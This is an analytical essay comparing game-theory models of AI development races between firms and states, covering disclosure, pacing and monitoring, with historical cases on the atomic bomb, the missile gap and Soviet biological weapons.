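Lower enmity improves safety more when teams know each other's capabilities. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level for a given capability gap, but raises the safety level of a team that knows only its own capability by a third. This is why the last two columns change order at µ = 1.5. They don't at µ = 3, because two teams are then much more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

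In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That describes today's companies less well, because they can test their own models and compare them with those their rivals release. The practical choice is now mostly between the last two columns.

### When luck matters

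In that model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A number m, called decisiveness, measures how reliably a better score leads to victory. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 60% of the time when m = 2, 77% when m = 6 and 98% when m = 20.

In the model, disclosing capabilities makes states compete less if they find they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners to get ahead if they find they are level. The first effect is stronger unless decisiveness and enmity are both high. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, full disclosure is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

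Luck makes disclosure safer because it reduces the reward for cutting corners, especially for evenly matched rivals. These rivals take the greatest risks under full disclosure, so they quickly become careful as luck grows more important. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and luck changes their incentives more slowly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one. If so, disclosure would be riskier if AGI mainly required more computing power and data for known methods than if it required a conceptual breakthrough. In Roussel and colleagues' model, certainty about the technology also favours racing.

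Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with historical cases. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, publicly showing that it was slightly ahead in space. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, then hurried the delayed American satellite project. An American launch failed in December and another succeeded in January. By contrast, most states that could build nuclear weapons but are far behind the nuclear powers, such as Argentina and Brazil, have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

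These cases fit the model only loosely. Sputnik shows that a visible narrow lead can speed up a rival, but a failed satellite launch is not a disaster for both sides. South Africa was hiding its programme mainly from superpowers that already had far larger arsenals, so its secrecy is weak evidence about how two equal competitors would behave.

### When a laggard gambles

A state that learns it is behind may keep competing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing to deploy a dangerous technology, where each can see how well the other understands it. In every period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.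 Each state's knowledge grows by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

The laggard gambles on deploying now if it would hate to lose and its technology gives it a real chance of winning. In a simplified case, suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, while deploying now carries an 11% risk of disaster. If deploying also gives it a 5% chance of winning, the gamble is worthwhile only if losing is at least 69% as bad as a disaster. If the chance of winning is 39%, losing only has to be 22% as bad.

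Stafford and colleagues compare rival states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level are unlikely to cheat if they might well be caught, and those far behind accept defeat. A runner who is only somewhat behind knows that cheating is the only way to win. So the danger falls when a hostile and capable laggard catches up, but it rises when the laggard had been too weak or too friendly to gamble, because it now has something worth deploying.

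In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two level teams that know each other's capabilities are the most dangerous pair. Stafford and colleagues find that a level race can be safer, because they assume that a state catches up by learning more about the technology, which also lets it deploy a given version more safely. They also focus on the safest stable outcome in each situation, so real rivals could end up less safe. Even so, their result is a reason for caution about disclosure between unequal rivals, because disclosure calms a laggard that has no hope of winning but may provoke one that has some.

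### Seeing a rival slow down

The teams in Armstrong's model and the states in Emery-Xu's choose their precautions once and cannot react to their rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. The paper addresses a proposal, made the same month by the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety work can catch up.

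Each firm develops its AI at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed speed g, below 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or grows as the firm gets further above it. Pacing means staying at the threshold by developing at speed g.

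A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk from racing is lower than this, both would rather race, and no agreement to pace can last. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, so slowing down alone is a mistake when the risk is lower than that.

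For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these two limits are 0.5 and 1. A risk of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster in one unit of time, and a risk of 1 means a 63% chance.

| Risk from racing | Which behaviour is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

The middle range works like the coordination game between governments. At a risk of 0.9, a firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe permanently. If the rival would never slow down, the leader would earn 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing from the start, so it races.

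Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less speed by waiting for it. If g rises to 0.9 and the risk above the threshold is constant, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms also have more reason to pace when they are more patient or the danger is greater. But if they are already far above the threshold, they may keep racing even when both have adopted the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be too dangerous.

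All of this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay, L, before a firm's new capabilities become visible and start to earn money. Each firm follows the grim trigger rule, pacing until it sees that its rival has raced. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, which the rival cannot close even at full speed.

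Pacing fails at any delay if the risk is below the lower limit, and can work at any delay if the risk is above the upper limit. Between the limits, pacing can work only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk, the longest workable delay is 0.09 units of time at a risk of 0.6 and 0.61 units at a risk of 0.9. If a unit of time is two years, those delays are about two months and nearly 15 months.

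The real figures and the safety threshold are unknown, though both firms in the model can see exactly where the threshold is. Two firms that disagreed about where it lies could each think the other was cheating. On the other hand, the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

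Fudenberg and Koh recommend letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow a company's internal progress and report it before release. Rivals would then learn of the progress sooner, leaving less time for a secret lead to grow.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows that faster news is not always better. In its model, firms cannot restart once they stop, and disaster can strike only while at least one is still advancing. A firm that stops first loses ground, and the danger continues until its rival notices and stops too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster, because neither gains by stopping first. In the paper's main example, this requires a delay of about 15 times the expected time to disaster.

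Suppose some rivals would never stop, and a firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to. If news of a stop takes three times as long as the expected time to disaster, two willing firms can still both stop on a known date. If news takes only as long as the expected time to disaster, that plan fails, because each firm would rather keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped. If the delay is half the expected time to disaster, a firm can risk stopping first, since a willing rival will follow quickly. An inspection system that speeds up the news, but not by enough, could therefore do harm.

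### Once a race is under way

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep holding back together, while in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a player who does not deploy AGI expects its rival to deploy it.

Whoever deploys first pays a cost I, and wins a prize V if the AI is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss D. Suppose I = 10, V = 100, π = 0.5, D = 300 and the follower gets no share of the prize. The leader expects 50 − 150 − 10 = −110, and the follower expects −150. Both lose, but the leader loses less, so each wants to be first. If D is 3,000, the leader expects −1,460 and the follower −1,500. The leader's advantage is still 40, because the expected loss from disaster is the same for both.

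Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy despite an expected loss. With these numbers and D = 300, it runs from 20 to 320. A bigger disaster widens the region because it raises the prize needed to justify the danger without changing the prize that tempts players to go first.

The result depends on leaving out the possibility that neither player deploys, which would give both of them 0. Tan defends the omission by saying that the model describes a race already in progress, in which the opponent's acceleration is the default. But the omission makes each player certain that its rival will race, and that certainty also makes racing the better choice in the simple two-country game, however great the danger. Tan's calculation shows how strong the pressure is on a player who believes its rival will race, but not whether that belief is correct.

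Seeing a rival's progress can change beliefs about its commitment to AGI. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would reduce pressure early in a race, because a leader that knows its rival is years away from AGI can take its time over safety. Near the end the effect reverses, because a laggard that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan would combine monitoring with an agreement to share the winnings. If the loser were guaranteed half, neither side would have a reason to go first.

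### What rivals should disclose

Several of these disagreements come from differences in what the rivals can see. Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, ask what happens when a rival's capability becomes visible. Fudenberg and Koh are mainly concerned with whether a firm can tell that its rival has slowed down or broken a promise to do so.

The other difference is whether there is time to respond. When each side chooses only once, knowing that its rival is level gives it a reason to cut corners, and the rival cannot punish or reward that choice later. When the race continues, the same knowledge lets each side make its restraint depend on the other's. Two level rivals that see each other clearly are in great danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's they are in a good position to pace themselves. Tan's laggard also sees its rival clearly, but a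 successful deployment would end the contest before the laggard could respond.

The riskiest kind of disclosure is therefore announcing how close a company is to its competitors when they have no agreement on mutual restraint, especially if the companies are hostile to each other and the route to AGI seems clear. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams in this position keep their knowledge private, though they conceded that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

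An evaluator could instead report only whether a company was keeping to an agreed limit. Rivals would learn enough to keep to the agreement themselves, without seeing a detailed ranking. They would still learn something about capabilities, because two companies that both stay just within the limit probably have similar capabilities. The reports would have to come quickly and begin well before AGI seemed near, so that a company that discovered a breach could still respond.

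Information about safety can also change a player's incentive to deploy first. In an extension of Tan's model, a player that considers itself more careful than its rival has an extra reason to do so. With D = 300, a player that thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 30% prefers to deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing. Good evidence that the rival is equally careful would remove that motive.

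Sharing safety techniques can make a disaster more likely. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys its most powerful technology while one is behind if the risk of disaster from deploying it is above about 20%. Below about 17%, both deploy it immediately. A modest safety improvement that cuts this risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such work until it can reduce the risk substantially.

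## The American atomic bomb and the missile gap: arming against an overestimated rival

In most of the models so far, a country can change its pace as soon as it revises its opinion of a rival. A real weapons programme has thousands of employees, factories, budgets and political sponsors, so it may continue after officials abandon the belief that started it. Two American programmes seem to show this. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first, and from 1957 it hurried to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Both efforts continued after these fears had proved false, though each also had other motives. At other times, American officials underestimated their rivals.

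### What the physicists knew about Germany

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had prepared with Leo Szilard, another physicist who had left Europe for America. They wanted to warn Roosevelt about Germany, tell him that the United States lacked good uranium ore, and persuade him to appoint a go-between with the physicists and help pay for their research (Library of Congress, 2020). Einstein (1939) offered two facts about Germany. The Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines they had seized, and the son of a senior German official named von Weizsäcker worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments.

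In his August 1939 letter to Roosevelt, Einstein wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines and that an institute in Berlin was repeating American uranium experiments. Neither fact showed that Germany was building a bomb. A government preparing for war might hoard any scarce material, and physicists in several countries were doing similar experiments that year. Einstein wrote only that the halt in sales "might perhaps be understood" on the ground that a senior German official's son worked at the institute. The émigré physicists behind the letter had better reasons for worry, which it left out. Two chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin only eight months earlier, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. The émigrés were willing to act on weak evidence because they thought a Nazi monopoly on such a weapon would be intolerable.

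The letter did not reach Roosevelt until October, and the US government spent little on uranium research before British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The Army took charge only in the summer of 1942, when it set up the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a congressional commission proposed that project as the model for an American drive to build AGI.

Germany made the opposite choice that same summer. In June 1942, Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists in the German programme thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Research continued on a modest scale.

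The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that American scientists were right to press for the bomb, given how little they knew in 1942. It argues that better intelligence might have made the project less necessary and freed resources worth 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. This may overestimate the value of better intelligence. Even with a perfect report of the June decision, Washington would have known only what Hitler wanted that month, and he could have changed his mind.

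### Why the work continued

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind the Allied armies to find out how far the Germans had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientists went through papers left behind by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, whom Einstein's letter had mentioned as the son of a German official. They learned that Germany had no bomb and had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Manhattan Project did not slow down, although the first American test was still eight months away.

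Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, asked to leave when he learned, towards the end of 1944, that Germany had given up on the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked him, because Soviet soldiers were then dying in their thousands to hold down the German army. But he stayed at the time because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, he said in remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*.

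Security officers first accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Their dossier contained invented conversations, which he easily refuted, and the chief of intelligence conceded that it was worthless. The chief let him go on condition that he tell nobody why he was leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and his colleagues never heard him argue that the project had lost its purpose.

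Many of those colleagues had joined because of Germany, and Rotblat later tried to work out why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral objection and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

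Rotblat wrote four decades later and relied on conversations, so his ranking of motives is only an impression. But none of the motives he lists depended on a German bomb. For physicists like him, other purposes replaced the original one. Groves, if Rotblat understood him correctly, had never thought Germany was the main point, so for him nothing important had changed.

The Manhattan Project also helped the Soviet Union become the second nuclear power. Soviet spies stole the project's secrets, and the article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without those secrets. This time American intelligence underestimated its rival. In July 1949 it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of a first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. Anyone who concluded from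 the German case that rivals are usually less advanced than they seem would have been badly wrong within five years.

### Sputnik and the missile estimates

American analysts began overestimating Soviet strength again in the mid-1950s, partly because of a Soviet air show. At the 1955 show, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* recounts that observers thought they had seen at least 20, which implied a fleet of up to 40. Estimates of Soviet bomber production rose sharply and were not close to accurate again until 1958.

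By then missiles were the greater worry. In August 1957 Moscow announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. That December the American intelligence agencies agreed in an estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), that the missile had "an extremely high priority" in Moscow and might already be a crash program. They expected the first ten missiles to be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought the Soviet Union could have 100 one year after that and 500 within two or three years.

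The figure of 500 described what Soviet industry could do, and the agencies had almost no evidence about whether it was trying to. They had to work out Moscow's plans from its tests and speeches. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". A CIA paper of June 1959 accepted this boast as fact, according to a once-secret history of the missile gap by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter. Bird and Bird reprint the history in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the subject.

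In late 1958 a panel of outside experts expected the Soviet Union to carry out another 20 to 30 missile test flights by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been 15. The members concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, contrary to the earlier belief in a crash effort. They still thought it could produce 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

The agencies adopted this view in February 1960 in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. The majority saw no sign of a crash programme and doubted that Moscow would pay for one, since it would draw resources from other priorities, provoke American countermeasures and still leave the Soviet Union open to retaliation. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented. He believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive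 military superiority" and would not settle for deterrence, so he predicted 880 missiles ready to launch by mid-1964. He and the majority had the same photographs and radar records, but their forecasts differed because they disagreed about how committed Moscow was.

The secretary of defense told Congress that there was no missile gap, explaining that analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do as well as what they could do. Some senators suspected that the administration had changed its method to get a more comfortable answer. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told a hostile hearing chaired by Lyndon Johnson that the lower forecasts also reflected new evidence. Dulles then ordered another search for the missiles.

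A working group investigated about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites. It reported in April 1960 that the only operational one was the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, according to a history released by the U.S. Department of Defense. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any trace of them. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

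In August 1960 US intelligence agencies issued *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. They admitted that they could not positively identify any operational site outside the test range, but still projected 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, depending on the agency. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence consisted of failures to find missiles, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

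### What the satellites showed

A spy plane could photograph only a strip of Soviet territory at a time. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable pictures than all 24 earlier spy flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for Western intelligence, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working missiles. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record that its analysts cut their estimate of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 from 150 to between 50 and 100. By September the satellites had covered more than half of the areas where missile sites were most likely, and the intelligence agencies lowered the estimate again.

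| Forecast | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
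| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also explained the error. The first Soviet missile worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so around 1958 Moscow had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor. American analysts had seen the missile tested repeatedly and naturally assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy it.

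Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear war planning, later remembered the September estimate as exactly four missiles, but the declassified text gives a range of 10 to 25. The figure of four came later, when *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) reported that the first model had never had more than four launchers at a single complex. In 1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs.

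The Air Force still maintained that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. One of its four reasons, given in a fuller text of the estimate, *NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), was that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Khrushchev was then threatening the Western position in Berlin, and the Air Force took his confidence as evidence of missiles, which is the inference a bluff is meant to produce.

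### How the bluff served Moscow and then harmed it

Khrushchev's claims that the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles were false, but he had good reasons to make them. His country was surrounded by American bomber bases and had few ways to strike back across the ocean. If Washington believed him, the claims would help deter an attack without the expense of building the missiles. Weapons and Warfare quotes his later admission that the first model had been "only a symbolic counterthreat to the United States". He could have made the same boasts with or without the missiles, but Sputnik made them believable and Soviet secrecy made them hard to check.

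Khrushchev's boasts did not deter the United States from competing. Bird and Bird report that after Sputnik the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, and by 1961 at the latest the real missile gap was in its favour. The bluff gained Khrushchev little even in the short term. His first campaign over Berlin, which began with a six-month ultimatum in late 1958, petered out when the NATO countries stood together.

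Khrushchev had exaggerated a weak missile programme, and exposure left him worse off than if he had kept quiet. Military and intelligence chiefs briefed President John F. Kennedy on plans for a surprise nuclear attack in July 1961, according to a document published by The American Prospect (1994). Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected the American lead in missiles to be large enough by late 1963 for such an attack to succeed. In October 1961 the administration said publicly that the Soviet Union was behind. Many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up the difference. The Soviet Union later did the opposite with biological weapons, hiding a strong programme behind a promise of restraint.

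### Whether politics mattered more than fear

Many Americans stood to gain from belief in a missile gap. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Democrats used leaked figures to attack President Eisenhower. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, argues that such interests drove the American response. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a gap "on which we are gambling with our survival". According to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Kennedy read in his morning newspaper, less than three weeks after taking office, that his own defence study had found no evidence of a gap.

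Self-interest helps explain why the agencies' estimates differed, but it is a weaker explanation for why they were all too high. In February 1960 the Army and Navy, which had reason to doubt the Air Force, predicted about 140 Soviet missiles for mid-1961, 35 times the true number. The State Department, which did not buy missiles, leaned towards 200. Kennedy's alarm may also have been sincere. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that nobody could rule out missiles in the unphotographed parts of Siberia until a satellite mission provided definitive proof in late 1961. Eisenhower prolonged the uncertainty by stopping spy flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement.

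Interests and false beliefs also reinforced each other. Politicians and generals could use the supposed missile gap only because nobody could disprove it. Once satellites disproved it, most of the agencies lowered their estimates within months, though the Air Force took longer.

The weapons programmes are harder to attribute to false belief. The main American missile, the Minuteman, entered service in October 1962, a year after the supposed gap had disappeared. The Strategic Air Command had talked of 10,000 Minutemen, and the United States eventually built about a tenth as many, according to Gresham, a military writer. That was still a very large force, given that the Soviet Union had recently been found to have four launchers.

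Although US intelligence agencies had overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had, they wrote in September 1961 that they still thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. A planner who accepted this judgment could reasonably continue the American buildup.

Another argument for new missiles did not depend on how many the Soviets had. In 1958 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that to deter an attack, a country needed forces that could survive one and strike back, rather than forces that matched its rival's. Missiles in concrete silos or submarines might survive an attack that destroyed bombers parked at a few bases. The discovery that there was no missile gap did not weaken this argument, but the argument does not explain why the United States needed as many as 1,000 Minutemen.

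The atomic bomb is therefore the clearer example of a programme that continued after the belief behind it was disproved. The Alsos mission showed that there was no German bomb threat, and the work did not pause. The satellite evidence of 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had no missile lead, but American officials still believed it was determined to build a large force, and within a decade it had built one.

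### When the estimates were too low

The missile gap convinced many people that the United States always exaggerated its rival's strength. In *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), Wohlstetter argued against the theory that American officials overestimated how many weapons the Soviet Union would build, added a safety margin and so committed themselves to unnecessary spending, which frightened Moscow into doing the same.

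In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested the first step of this theory by comparing 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, made by secretaries of defense between 1962 and 1971, with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and the top only nine times. For ICBMs, the middle figure averaged two thirds of the true number. Beyond the launchers it had already finished or begun at the time of each forecast, the Soviet Union added about three times as many as expected.

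In their October 1963 estimate, for example, U.S. intelligence agencies saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match the United States in numbers, and predicted that it would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969. The Soviet Union had 720 by October 1967. By 1972 the count had reached 1,527, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972).

Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed officials into underestimating the Soviet force. They also assumed that Soviet leaders shared a view then popular in America, that a country needs only enough missiles to destroy a few cities. The Soviet force seemed to confirm this when it levelled off for a time at around 200 missiles. He added that the overestimates of 1957 to 1961 were partly a reaction to the Soviet Union testing an ICBM sooner than analysts had expected. In those years analysts also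 underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles by roughly as much as they overestimated ICBMs, because they assumed that Soviet leaders cared more about hitting America than about hitting Europe.

This is strong evidence against the idea that governments always overestimate their rivals. It is weaker evidence against the account of 1957 to 1961, because Wohlstetter accepted that the estimates from those years were too high. He also argued that a bigger expected threat need not lead to more spending, because it can make a response look futile, and pointed out that American spending on strategic forces had fallen from a high plateau between 1956 and 1961. But this means spending was high during the years of the supposed bomber and missile gaps, which fits the theory he was attacking at least as well as his own.

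His figures also could not show why the Soviet Union built so much. On the spiral reading, it was responding to an American build-up that had begun with a false alarm. On the deterrence reading, it wanted to get ahead, so it kept building after the United States had levelled off at about 1,000 missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) still argues for the second view, and complains that few believers in an action-reaction cycle know Cold War history.

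Paul Warnke, a former defence official, answered Wohlstetter in 1975 without disputing his numbers. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), written by his grandson, recounts that Paul Warnke compared the United States and the Soviet Union to apes on a treadmill. When the Soviet Union began to deploy missile defences in the 1960s, the United States built its own and put several warheads on each of its missiles to get through the Soviet defences. Moscow then took similar steps. Paul Warnke proposed that Washington suspend many of its new weapons programmes and see whether Moscow held back in return.

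American forecasts soon rose again. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) notes that some intelligence projections had the Soviet Union reaching 14,000 such warheads by the mid-1980s. It deployed fewer than half that many.

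## Biological weapons after 1969: a renunciation that was not believed and a promise that was broken

In 1975 Paul Warnke proposed that the United States suspend some weapons programmes and see whether the Soviet Union held back too. The United States had already tried this with biological weapons, which it gave up in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. About two years later Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own biological weapons programme, and a few months after that they signed a treaty promising not to have one. Western governments had no inside account of the programme until 1989.

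### Why the United States gave up its weapons

President Richard Nixon explained the decision in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He announced that the United States would dispose of its stocks and do only defensive research, and he hoped other countries would follow the example.

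The documents that Wampler (2001) collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* also show more practical reasons for the decision. The Vietnam War had made the programme unpopular, and officials expected the criticism to grow. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also sent studies to Henry Kissinger, his former colleague and Nixon's national security adviser. The studies concluded that the weapons were dangerous and of little military use.

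The United States was therefore giving up weapons it hardly wanted, which made the decision easier but also made it a weak signal. A Soviet general who thought germ weapons were useless could believe Nixon and still learn little about American intentions, while one who thought they were valuable would find it hard to believe that any country had given them up.

Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, warned that inconsistent policy had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity", and urged the White House to publicise the decision widely. The United States let American and foreign journalists watch it destroy the stocks. But the secret order behind the announcement, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it. This was reasonable, since nobody can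 prepare a defence against an unknown weapon, but it meant that some permitted work would look much like weapons research.

### A treaty without inspections

Earlier arms control talks had always treated biological and chemical weapons together. Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final text. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), they removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections.

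Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It prohibits developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins except for peaceful or protective purposes. The same laboratory can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its owners' intent, and the treaty gave outsiders no right to inspect it.

### The Soviet programme and its civilian cover

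The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since about 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was achieving so little that military commanders considered ending it, according to one of its scientists cited in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Zilinskas credits the programme's revival to General Yefim Smirnov, who ran it, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

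Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the science. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov persuaded officials to pay for modern biotechnology by arguing that the Pentagon would probably make weapons with it. According to a possibly apocryphal story, he said the party would not fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed for their 2012 history of the programme considered Ovchinnikov its most influential advocate.

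The expanded programme included a new organisation, Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian work but secretly answered to the defence ministry. Other parts of the programme belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in all, including at least seven or eight that were to start making weapons only if a major war seemed likely. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director before he defected in 1992, told Congress that the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s (*Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, 1998).

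Biopreparat's cover story was plausible because the Soviet Union had a large biotechnology industry that made medicines and food supplements. In 1974 the government issued a decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. An outsider who learned of a new institute would have had an innocent explanation for it. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 history, quotes that history's judgment that Western intelligence on the programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value".

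### Why Soviet officials doubted Nixon

Every scientist from the secret Soviet laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had to attend KGB briefings. The briefers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. The claim was hard to disprove because the briefers acknowledged that Nixon had closed the military laboratories but said the work had moved to universities and private companies.

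In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were being converted for cancer research. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the building much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

Even a better tour might not have changed his mind. Suppose a Soviet analyst believed there was a 60% chance that the Americans had a secret programme. They could certainly show him an empty laboratory if they had stopped, but they could probably also do so nine times out of ten if they were cheating. Seeing it should lower his estimate only to 57%. A long search that found nothing would be better evidence. If Soviet spies had a 10% chance each year of discovering a real programme, twenty years without finding one should lower the estimate from 60% to about 15%.

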